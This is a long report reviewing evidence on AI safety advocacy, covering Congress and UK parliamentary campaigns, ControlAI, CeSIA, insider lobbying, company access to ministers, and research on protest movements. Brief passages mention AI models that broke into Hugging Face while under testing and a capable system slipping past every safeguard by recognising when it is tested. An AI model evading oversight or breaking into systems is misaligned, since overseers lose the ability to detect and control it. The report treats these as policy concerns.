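The experiment casts doubt on the idea that officials will listen only to arguments about growth or China. But the emails were sent before ChatGPT was released, and neither frame was about extinction or loss of control. A story that gets attention can also reduce support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) reported that narratives could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

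Expert evidence can change officials' policy preferences as well as what they read. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented American local and state policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates. The policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence, even when it was awkward for their party. Advocates could expect a similar response to well-documented facts, such as safety test results. Experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction, so Lee's result is weak evidence of how officials would respond to an estimate of it.

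### Whether Congress follows the public

Advocates can also try to reach legislators through the public. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether public discussion of AI predicted discussion in Congress. Schiff collected 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress. He used keyword lists to find posts about innovation, ethics or competition with other countries.

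Members of Congress together posted about AI six or seven times in an average week. In weeks when public posts were one standard deviation higher (a large but not unusual rise), Congress posted about 22% more than average. The increase was 20% for posts about innovation, 13% for ethics (which could have been due to chance), and only 4% for competition.

The share of Congress's AI posts that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the share of the public's posts that did so rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress probably got their interest in ethics from somewhere other than the public, perhaps from academics and campaigners.

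Schiff warns that his results don't prove cause and effect, since the same event could prompt both voters and politicians to post. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to be typical voters. The study therefore gives advocates some reason to think that public attention reaches Congress, but little to think that Congress adopts the public's framing of the issue.

Studies of lobbying in Europe suggest that advocates should also consider what their allies are saying. Klüver, Mahoney and Opper (2015) found that the frames interest groups used with the European Commission varied with the type of group and with the department responsible for the proposal. Junk and Rasmussen (2019) found that advocates were more successful when others on their side used the same frame, and that emphasising a frame alone made little difference. If this holds for AI, groups that each tailor their wording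 to a different audience may do worse than groups that all repeat the same message. But a side that agrees on a frame may also be better organised in other ways, which could explain its success.

### Meetings on Capitol Hill

In May and June 2023, Orpheus, an employee of the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. The Center is the non-profit that published that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Orpheus and hath discuss the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Orpheus had expected staff to dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction, but found that most were open-minded and many were grateful to meet someone who would explain what a large language model was.

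Staff interest seldom led to action. Staffers often seemed worried about extinction but were glad to leave the problem to somebody else. About one office in ten was considering introducing a bill or playing a major part in someone else's. Orpheus could think of only about four staffers who both cared a great deal about extinction and could help with legislation.

Many congressional staffers asked whether Orpheus had a draft bill for the licensing scheme under discussion. Orpheus did not, and later concluded that offices take advocates who bring one more seriously. Orpheus had also mentioned loss of control only as one danger in a longer list, and would emphasise it more if doing the meetings again. These are one person's impressions. Staffers are also polite to visitors, which Orpheus tried to allow for by looking for more reliable signs of interest, such as introductions to colleagues.

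By 2024, some members of Congress wanted more than general warnings. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had called himself "freaked out" by the most advanced models a year earlier, said fear was not enough to justify a law. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said. Jay Obernolte, who had talked with IBM and its allies for months, called licences for advanced models "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers. Industry lobbying may have changed their minds, or they may have wanted better evidence once the novelty wore off. Advocates could not cite the Hugging Face break-in until two years later.

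### The statement British parliamentarians signed

ControlAI began briefing members of the British parliament in September 2024 and asked them to support a short statement. The statement begins by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for the risk of extinction to be treated as a global priority. It then says that specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to introduce the binding regulation it has promised.

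When ControlAI showed the statement to several MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026, according to ControlAI. The sentence on extinction may have been easier to accept because it only reports what experts have said, so signatories do not have to judge whether the experts are right. The government had also already promised the statement's proposed remedy.

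*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* lists five steps in the campaign: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. Leticia García Martínez, the policy adviser who gave most of the early briefings, first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, then found that more of the others replied to cold emails than she had expected. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) advises advocates to keep writing to people who don't answer, because success often depends on being at the top of an inbox at the right moment.

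A briefing took about 45 minutes. García Martínez began by handing parliamentarians the 2023 statement and letting them read the signatories' names, since they had no reason to believe a stranger's assertion that AI could cause extinction. If they suspected the company heads of hype, she pointed out that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

She then explained that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they do not fully understand how the systems work. She argued that AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe before the public uses them, as engineers must for bridges and aircraft. To show that voters cared, she brought newspaper articles and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

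About 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Another interrupted to ask what to do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since tried to suggest practical steps earlier in meetings.

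Recruiting the first ten supporters was the hardest part. The number grew steadily until it reached 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. García Martínez found that a parliamentarian's background, such as experience in computer science, affected a meeting more than their party did.

By May 2025, about one in three of the parliamentarians she briefed had signed. A year later the rate was about 48.5%. The statement then had 125 signatories, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The later rate covers only people who met ControlAI before they had decided to support the statement. Even if it applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings, the briefings would account for fewer than 80 signatures, so many signatories probably joined without needing one. ControlAI's supporters also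 sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

### A comparison with eight other campaigns

To find out whether 125 signatures was a good result, lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which was founded by some ControlAI staff and collaborates with the organization. They disclosed this conflict of interest and noted that ControlAI had commented on a draft.

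| Campaign | Support it gathered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 signatures on a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
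| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signatories | About 3 years |
| Results UK | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months |

They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they had found. It had about three full-time staff working on the British parliament and no contacts there at the start. It was also raising a danger that few politicians had considered, whereas Zero Hour began after parliament had declared a climate emergency. The other campaigns were well known and relatively successful, which made the comparison harder for ControlAI.

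But the table mixes different kinds of support. Joining a parliamentary group is easier than backing a specific policy, and local councillors are easier to recruit than MPs. ControlAI's total also includes many legislators who aren't MPs. Its Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so only about 46 were MPs. The People's Pledge recruited nearly twice as many MPs in less time, although it had a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's early support.

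The assessment counts ControlAI's signatures from December 2024, but García Martínez says that ControlAI began briefing and asking for support that September. Counting from September lowers the average from about eight signatures a month to about six, which is still higher than Zero Hour's average of fewer than four.

The comparison is reasonable evidence that ControlAI recruits parliamentarians quickly for a small organisation. It does not support the larger claim that further funding would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, because it includes no measure of any effect on that risk. By contrast, parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the Big Ask campaign began.

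### Why they signed

ControlAI can only brief people who agree to meet it, and they are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore its emails. The 125 signatories are 48.5% of the parliamentarians it briefed, but only about 9% of all parliamentarians in Britain. Self-selection could also explain part of the rise from one in three. As the campaign grew, more meetings came through supporters, who would tend to introduce the colleagues most likely to agree. News about AI and a growing list of respected supporters may also have helped.

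Self-selection probably doesn't explain all the signatures. Most of the parliamentarians knew little about AI before the meeting, so few can have had firm views about superintelligence. Many would probably not have signed if nobody had asked them. But ControlAI gave broadly the same pitch to everyone, so it is impossible to tell whether its frankness about extinction gained or lost it signatures.

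An experiment could separate these explanations. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had heard about a bill with those who had not. ControlAI could similarly choose at random which parliamentarians to invite first, or begin half its briefings with extinction and half with cyber-attacks.

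A signature shows more than a polite conversation does because it puts the signatory's name on ControlAI's website, where voters and party leaders can see it. But it does not commit the signatory to a particular law. Ted Lieu signed a statement on the risk of extinction and later said, in 2024, that he would need to know the specific threat. He may have seen no contradiction, since a person can consider a danger important without knowing what to do about it.

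The British campaign at least gave its supporters opportunities to do more. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that ControlAI helped draft. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter, published by ControlAI, asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement, because a ban is a much larger demand than regulation. However, the letter came after the Hugging Face break-in, which may have persuaded some signatories more than ControlAI did.

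### The amendment and the bill

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text of the amendment, New Clause 12, which was proposed for a government bill on cyber security. The amendment would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. The government would also have had to report to parliament every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

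This suited the bill, which was already about protecting computer systems and essential services. It may also explain why the clause was narrow. An emergency had to involve an AI system available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a similar incident in a British data centre might not have qualified as an emergency.

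Alex Sobel and his co-sponsors tabled the amendment, New Clause 12, in March 2026, and it was grouped with others for debate in the House of Commons on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments MPs voted on that day, all of which they rejected. New Clause 12 was not among them, and the bill then passed its final Commons stage without it.

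The break-in at Hugging Face became public the following month. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take up his "kill switch". Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed one in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the government rejected the idea.

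Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, under a procedure that lets a backbencher argue for a new law in a short speech. The government said the bill was not the right approach, so it had little chance of becoming law. Its second reading, when MPs debate a bill's general principles, was due on 13 November. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers and peers. Ministers, who met AI companies hundreds of times during the campaign, had rejected both of ControlAI's main proposals.

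## Working from inside: how access is gained and what it yields

ControlAI won the support of many British parliamentarians but rarely met the ministers who rejected its proposals. Political scientists have long studied why governments consult some groups regularly and ignore others, and how much the favoured groups gain.

### Insider strategy and insider status

In *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, Marsh, Toke and colleagues credit the insider-outsider distinction to the British political scientist Wyn Grant, who introduced it in a 1978 working paper. Grant defines an insider group as one that government regards as legitimate and consults regularly, and an outsider group as one that either does not want that relationship or cannot get it.

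tutor2u's *Insider pressure group*, a study guide for British students, gives the National Farmers' Union and the British Medical Association as examples of insiders. Such groups pay for their access with restraint. They keep confidences, support their arguments with evidence, avoid disruptive tactics and drop demands that officials would find unacceptable. Some insiders are "prisoners", which depend on government in some way. An AI testing company that lived on government contracts would be in that position, and might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed the department paying it.

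Grant's definition combines a group's strategy, which the group chooses, with its status, which officials decide. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994) wanted to separate the two in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*. Any group can write memos, ask for meetings and stay away from protests, but that doesn't oblige a minister to call them. ControlAI uses an insider strategy and has good access to backbenchers, but hardly any status with the ministers responsible for AI. A large AI company could criticise the government in the newspapers and still get a meeting, because officials need to know what it plans to build.

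Insider status also comes in degrees. Maloney and colleagues distinguished consultation from bargaining and negotiation, and found that only a few of the groups officials consulted had a privileged position. They called the rest "peripheral insiders". For example, a department may send a draft policy to 200 organisations but change it in response to only three. Grant similarly wrote in *Pressure Politics* (2004) that a new British code on consultation should help groups put their views to government, but that traditional insiders kept some advantages.

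In *The Expanding Core and Varying Degrees of Insiderness*, Fraussen, Beyers and Donas measured the insider status of interest groups in Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, by how extensively each group was represented on the government's advisory councils. Many kinds of groups had seats, but business associations and trade unions dominated the inner circle. Supporters of an AI safety group therefore learn very little about its influence from an announcement that it has joined an advisory body.

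### What officials get in return

In a 2002 article on business lobbying in the European Union, Pieter Bouwen described access as something officials grant organisations in exchange for information their institution lacks. The European Commission drafts laws, so it mainly needs technical expertise. The European Parliament wants to know what a whole European industry needs, and the Council, where national governments meet, wants to know what matters to each country's own industry. A group that is useful to one institution can therefore have little to offer another.

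Fraussen and colleagues write that officials judge a group's legitimacy by its economic power, its expertise or its political support. AI safety groups have no economic power and most have few members, so they rely mainly on expertise. Companies also have expertise, and they know more than anyone else about their own unreleased models. Advocates do best when they give officials information that companies have little reason to volunteer, such as how a developer could game a safety test.

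The exchange theory does not explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that legislators care about more issues than they have time for, and that lobbyists give their allies free research, political intelligence and labour to help them do more on the lobbyist's issue.

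Suppose a congressional office would need 100 hours to prepare an AI bill and can spare only 50. An advocacy group supplies a sound draft that cuts the work to 40 hours. The office can now introduce the bill with ten hours left over, although the legislator's opinion of AI has not changed. An office that disliked the bill would not use even a good draft.

This would explain why congressional staff kept asking Orpheus, of the Center for AI Safety, for a draft bill. But free help can't create allies, and Orpheus had found very few. Where officials have never thought about superintelligence, someone has to persuade a few of them before anyone can help with their work.

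### How often lobbying changes policy

The best-known study of lobbying in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. The researchers asked a sample of lobbyists what issues they had been working on, which produced a list of 98, including some that never reached the newspapers. They interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues, but where it did, the change was usually substantial.

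Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this mainly to the strength of the status quo. Defenders of an existing policy need to block a new one at only one stage, while supporters of the new policy have to get it through every stage. Officials also have little attention to spare. People who want a new AI law therefore start at a disadvantage, and several years without a result would be normal even for a competent campaign. Once a law passes, they have the advantage of defending the status quo.

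*Does Money Buy Power* (2007), a conference paper from the same project, reports that rich organisations were no more likely than poor ones to be on the winning side. Businesses had far more resources than citizen groups, but they often fought one another, and some allied with citizen groups. The two sides of an issue therefore tended to have fairly equal resources.

AI safety advocates should be careful about taking comfort from this. They would need wealthy allies of their own, and few businesses profit from strict rules on advanced AI. The project also sampled issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it would miss any proposal that money had kept from becoming an issue.

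*Before the Roll Call* provides more direct evidence about insider work. It examined dozens of provisions of two complex bills in committees of the US House of Representatives. Groups that lobbied committee staff tended to get more of what they wanted, though this may be partly because groups probably spend more time with staff who already like their proposals. Groups did worse when others opposed them, and they did not always win even when the public could not see what was happening.

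In *Insiders versus Outsiders* (2016), Dür and Mateo used a survey of more than 880 associations in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and Spain to study which groups choose which tactics. Business groups mostly sought direct contact with decision-makers, had good access to the executive, and influenced policy when it was hard to interest the public in the subject. Citizen groups, such as environmental and consumer organisations, put more effort into mobilising the public, found legislators easier to reach than ministries, and did best on issues that suited a public campaign.

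On this evidence, ControlAI's preference for parliamentarians is typical of a citizen group. A safety group that concentrates on ministries needs a good reason, because its opponents usually have the advantage there.

### A bazooka, an assistant and an adviser

Charbel-Raphael, co-founder of CeSIA, the French group that works mostly through private memos, gave such a reason in the summer of 2026. *The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) describes three ways of dealing with an official.

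He calls the first "the bazooka". The advocate delivers a prepared briefing without spending much time on what the official needs. Newcomers with technical training often do this because they believe there is very little time. If the message doesn't persuade the official at the first meeting, the relationship may not recover.

An advocate who wants to be useful to an official starts by finding out what the official is working on that month. The advocate then sends a short note on a question that puzzles the official, or introduces them to someone they should know, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophic risk. Often the most welcome note shows that another official document already contains a proposed measure's wording, so the official can adopt the measure without political risk. For the same purpose, CeSIA uses a poll in which French respondents supported "red lines" for AI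 by nine to one.

Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the advocate's real concern. By then the advocate is a trusted adviser and can speak frankly to someone who wants to hear the answer. Charbel-Raphael adds that an advocate must at some point say what they really believe, or risk becoming a sycophant.

He thinks the right approach depends on how many people matter. ControlAI can be blunt in a first meeting because Britain has hundreds of MPs, and offending one does little harm. In a French ministry, perhaps three or four people matter to AI policy, and they all know one another.

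Countries also differ in where they make decisions. British prime ministers come from parliament, and backbenchers can sometimes force a government to act. In France, the president's office sets the general direction, while the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the country's AI safety institute does. Much of the legislation comes from Brussels. Charbel-Raphael would therefore rather brief two or three of the officials involved than try to convert the French parliament, though if he had three times as many staff, he would assign a third of them to parliamentarians. He extends the argument to the G7 and the OECD, where governments negotiate and there is no parliament to lobby.

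Dür and Mateo's results do not refute him, because the executive may make the decisions whether or not citizen groups are good at influencing it. But the results suggest that CeSIA's few successes may be hard for other groups to repeat.

CeSIA's claimed successes are changes of wording. The G7 has a reporting framework under which AI companies answer a published questionnaire, and CeSIA says it secured questions about whistleblower protection and the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It also says that UNESCO's draft report on red lines covered how people use AI but almost nothing about how AI systems themselves behave, and that UNESCO's working group accepted the missing part after CeSIA objected and drafted it. Outsiders can compare the texts in both cases. If CeSIA's account is right, both changes meet this report's definition of policy influence, although neither text forces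 a company to do anything.

### Why insiders settle for small gains

One of Charbel-Raphael's main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they were already comfortable with. An adviser who judges success by citations will learn to recommend what officials want to hear, and will be cited more while influencing them less. Charbel-Raphael takes the objection seriously. A better measure would count only recommendations that officials had first resisted or clearly had not thought of. It would include the UNESCO passage and exclude most routine citations.

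He suspects that insiders and outsiders also disagree about a technical idea, defence in depth, which holds that several imperfect safeguards together give good protection. Insiders tend to believe in it. Suppose each of five safeguards would miss a dangerous AI system one time in five. If they fail independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But a capable system might get past all of them with a single ability, such as recognising when people are testing it, and they could then fail together as often as one time in five.

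Spending a year adding a rule on whistleblowers makes sense to an advocate who believes the first figure but looks like a waste to one who believes the second. Charbel-Raphael concedes that the technical safeguards may fail together, but expects legal ones to be more independent, because an audit, a limit on deployment and a liability rule fail for different reasons. That is true of ordinary mistakes, but a government hostile to regulation could abolish all three at once.

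### Placing people inside government

Advocates can become officials instead of advising them. Fellowship programmes train people in AI policy and help them find work in government. Charbel-Raphael reports that Horizon, which works in the United States, and Talos and ML4Good, which work mainly in Europe, have each placed a few people in important institutions. When an outside body pays a fellow's salary, it provides the kind of subsidy Hall and Deardorff described, because an understaffed office gets an expert for free.

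A fellow can write the memo that a senator reads before a hearing, which a visiting lobbyist cannot. But a fellow also has to work on what the senator cares about. *AI Governance and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor* (Booth, 2025), by a computer scientist who had advised the US Senate, focuses on consumer protection law, particularly in financial services, and on gaps in regulation. People who take such a job hoping to spend it on superintelligence may not be able to.

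Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from present harms and towards licensing rules that suited the leading companies. Defenders can answer that the American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and that senators can ignore a fellow's advice. That answer is stronger if the office and the fellow both disclose who pays, because a legislator may otherwise mistake a funder's opinion for neutral expertise.

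People also move between governments and the AI companies they oversee. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic after she left in 2025. There is no sign that either favoured a company while in office, and governments can hardly test advanced models without hiring people who understand them. The worry is that an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid a quarrel with it, as does a safety researcher whose savings are in the company's shares. Advocates inside a company may know more about its models than any regulator, but such incentives can make it hard for them to say that the company should stop.

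### An order, an institute and a code

The American executive order of October 2023 was one of the largest gains that insiders could claim. It required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. In December 2023, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a policy research institute, had played a key role in drafting the order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. If the report is right, a small number of well-placed people changed the text of a national policy within months, which no public campaign on AI had done.

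The order was weaker than its reputation. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, pointed out that a company could have reported that its model was risky and then released it anyway. Others replied that having to report bad results gives a company a strong incentive to have fewer of them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before there was much time to see how it would work in practice.

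Britain's institute has lasted longer. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, and it survived both Labour's election victory in 2024 and a later change of name. Charbel-Raphael lists the people who persuaded Sunak and shaped the institute's agenda among those whose work the public never saw. But Britain still lacks the binding requirements on developers that Labour had promised. The American institute also outlived the order, under another name and with very little money. Both governments kept their testers, who are useful even to a government that doesn't want to regulate, but did without the duties on companies.

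The European Union's Code of Practice is different because it is based on a law. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the code, completed in July 2025, sets out how they can meet them. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Charbel-Raphael writes that the EU's AI Office first planned to draft the code with industry alone, until someone persuaded it to include civil society. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

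A new president cannot cancel the code with a signature, the way Trump cancelled Biden's order, but it still depends on officials. Charbel-Raphael expects its fate to depend on how well the AI Office works and whether the responsible commissioner will fine American companies during a geopolitical crisis. He also notes that the Act does not cover military uses of AI or models that companies use only internally. Insiders helped write the code, but they could do so only because the European Parliament had insisted on rules for the models it covers.

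Elections are a serious objection to relying on access to the executive, since an adviser's contacts can all lose their jobs on the same day. Charbel-Raphael accepts this objection. Parliamentary work is slower but less vulnerable to elections, because some supporters usually keep their seats. An insider who expects a change of government can prepare by getting as much as possible written into law, and by getting to know civil servants and opposition members as well as the minister's staff.

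### The Center for AI Policy

Access can also disappear because an organisation runs out of money, as happened to the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025 after two years of lobbying Congress. It wrote a model bill to create a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. Each year it also proposed smaller measures, such as protection for whistleblowers.

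Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings for over 150 of them. Green-Lowe estimated that the average staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so an advocate who got half an hour had done well.

A former employee who described the closure wrote that "we don't really know" what the Center achieved, but there were some definite results. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, which gave one safety office more powers and protected the financial independence of safety officials. The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in press releases. It meant most of its 400 meetings to prepare for a future crisis, so the small number of edits may not be a fair measure of them. It wanted to have a bill ready, and people in Congress who trusted it, when a crisis made Congress willing to act.

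That crisis arguably came in July 2026 with the Hugging Face break-in, a year after the Center closed. Its former staff had kept the drafts and offered them to any successor, but they could not hand over the relationships they had built with staffers over two years in the same way.

According to the former employee, the Center closed partly because it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. People familiar with its funders said these mistakes were the main cause. But funders also considered advocacy riskier than research, because a bad campaign can leave a flawed law in place or turn AI into a partisan issue. The former employee was fairly confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety spending went to direct advocacy, and someone familiar with the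 funding gave a best guess of 2.5%. American tax law also discourages such donations, since donors cannot deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby.

Some readers suspected a financial motive. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, is married to Anthropic's president. Neither had a financial reason to want strict licensing. The conflict of interest is real, but the case that it determined what happened to the Center is weak. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes his money, supported the Center. Several other funders without such ties did not. An advocacy group that relies on two or three donors is in danger even if all of them act in good faith, because a single donor's change of mind could force it to close.

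### Work that nobody can check

The Center at least left a public record, whereas about 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters to a single policymaker. In a comment under *The invisible side of AI governance*, a reader called Tom, who works closely with French AI safety groups, argued that such work has "no correction loop", because nobody can criticise a memo they haven't seen. If only three or four people matter and an adviser gives them bad advice, that adviser may end every other safety group's access to them without anyone finding out why.

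Tom also doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the outcomes it partly claimed. Charbel-Raphael had opened his essay with a long list of achievements, from the British institute to the Code of Practice, and asked who was responsible for each. He then said that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of those discussions and that he did not know who deserved credit for many of the achievements. The list is evidence that somebody did important work out of sight, but readers can learn little from it about how often such work fails, because it includes only successes. When a colleague of his suggested that public pressure had opened the doors, he partly agreed but said that "someone still had to walk through them."

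Tom's remedy was for advisers to explain openly what they think and why, so that officials trust them for being right and not for providing political cover. This would help with sycophancy, but it wouldn't let a donor compare two secretive organisations. Advocates could make that easier without betraying confidences by giving an outside evaluator a dated copy of each memo and a note of what they expected to change. The evaluator could then compare these with the policy a year later. Charbel-Raphael and the Center's former employee both complain that funders prefer work with visible results, but funders have a fair excuse for that preference until insiders accept some check of this kind.

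### The companies' greater access

Advocates who get into a ministry will find that companies are already there. lgonza and a co-author, allies of ControlAI who assessed its campaign, counted British ministers' published meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found 530 across all departments, including 314 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or about five a week. Industry voices at that department outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry combined had 28. ControlAI had none at the department and about one across the whole government.

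The count is too low because the published records leave out meetings with special advisers, informal contacts and much of the work of companies' own lobbying staff. But a department responsible for technology has to talk to technology companies, and many of the conversations may have been about data centres or investment rather than safety. ControlAI had also chosen to concentrate on backbenchers. The figures show whom ministers heard from, but showing influence would require comparing what companies asked for with what ministers then did.

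Still, the imbalance fits Grant's observation in *Pressure Groups* (2005) that British governments continued to favour a close relationship with big business. The imbalance also makes the reassuring finding about money in Washington harder to apply, because that finding depended on rich organisations being on both sides of an issue.

Safety groups cannot match industry's access just by asking for more meetings. At that one department, people from outside industry would have needed more than 200 extra meetings in 15 months to do so. A well-timed memo from someone the minister's adviser trusts might be as useful as several meetings. Otherwise, Dür and Mateo's results suggest that citizen groups have their best chance when they can turn a technical question into one that voters care about, because a minister then has to consider people who were not in the meeting.

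## Pressure from outside: protest, mass campaigns and radical groups

If ministers will not meet them, advocates can still try to reach the voters those ministers depend on, or put pressure on the companies they want to restrain. They write to representatives, march, organise boycotts and go on hunger strike.

### How outside pressure is meant to work

In *Outside Lobbying* (1998), the American political scientist Ken Kollman argued that interest groups appeal to the public to show politicians what voters already care about and to make more voters care.

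Politicians can usually learn from polls which side of an issue voters take, but it is harder to learn whether voters will remember the issue on election day. A group that gets thousands of people to write letters or travel to a rally gives politicians evidence that they will, because few people go to such trouble over something that doesn't matter to them. Actions that take less effort are weaker evidence. If a website writes the email and the supporter only has to press a button, 500 emails are poor evidence that the issue will affect 500 votes. This may be one reason why emails from ControlAI's supporters produced so few signatures.

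A senator who sees only 25 people at a rally about human extinction may conclude that the subject is safe to ignore, regardless of polling on regulation.

Kollman's second reason draws on E. E. Schattschneider's argument in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the side losing a private dispute gains by bringing in bystanders. AI safety groups have far fewer meetings with British ministers than companies do, and large majorities tell pollsters they want AI regulated, so the groups have good reason to widen the conflict. But bystanders bring their own concerns, and a dispute about superintelligence may turn into one about electricity bills.

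Protesters can also harm a target directly. Strikers stop production, boycotters reduce sales, and people who gather outside an office every day damage a company's reputation and take up its managers' time. This can work without public sympathy if the protesters can withhold something the target needs. A few hundred AI engineers could do that by resigning, unlike the same number of people protesting in the street.

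### What earlier movements won

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* classifies a sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 by whether they won acceptance, new advantages, both or neither. Twenty won both (a full response), 22 won neither (collapse), six won only new advantages and five won only acceptance. About half therefore won new advantages.

A group's demands made a large difference to its success. Only one of the 16 groups that wanted to replace or destroy their opponents won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37. A ban on superintelligence would leave AI companies in existence, so demanding one isn't strictly the same as trying to replace or destroy them. But a company that has promised its investors superintelligence may fight a ban as hard as it would fight for its survival.

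Gamson's most controversial finding was that six of the eight groups that used violence won new advantages, while none of the seven that suffered violence without fighting back did. He thought groups tended to use violence when they were already strong and confident, which would make it a symptom of success more than a cause. Eight groups are also a small sample, and a fight between strikers and company guards in the 1890s is a poor guide to how people today would respond to an attack on a chief executive's family home.

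Jack Goldstone re-examined Gamson's data in 1980 and doubted that tactics or organisation mattered much. He found that most groups that did not want to displace their opponents eventually won something, and that they tended to win during national crises such as wars and depressions. If he is right, an AI safety group's main task is to survive until a crisis. The Center for AI Policy had planned for a crisis but closed a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

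Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) provides better evidence about violence because it compares places with different kinds of Black-led protest in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Newspapers and members of Congress also gave more attention to civil rights after those protests, especially when police or white mobs had attacked the marchers. When the protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and riots.

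Wasow used rainfall to estimate how violent protests affected votes. Riots broke out in many cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but were less likely where it rained. Rain in April should not otherwise affect how people vote in November, so comparing votes in wet and dry places can show the effect of the riots. He estimated that the riots moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election. That range is wide, and the method has a weakness because rain falls on whole regions at once and regions differ politically in other ways.

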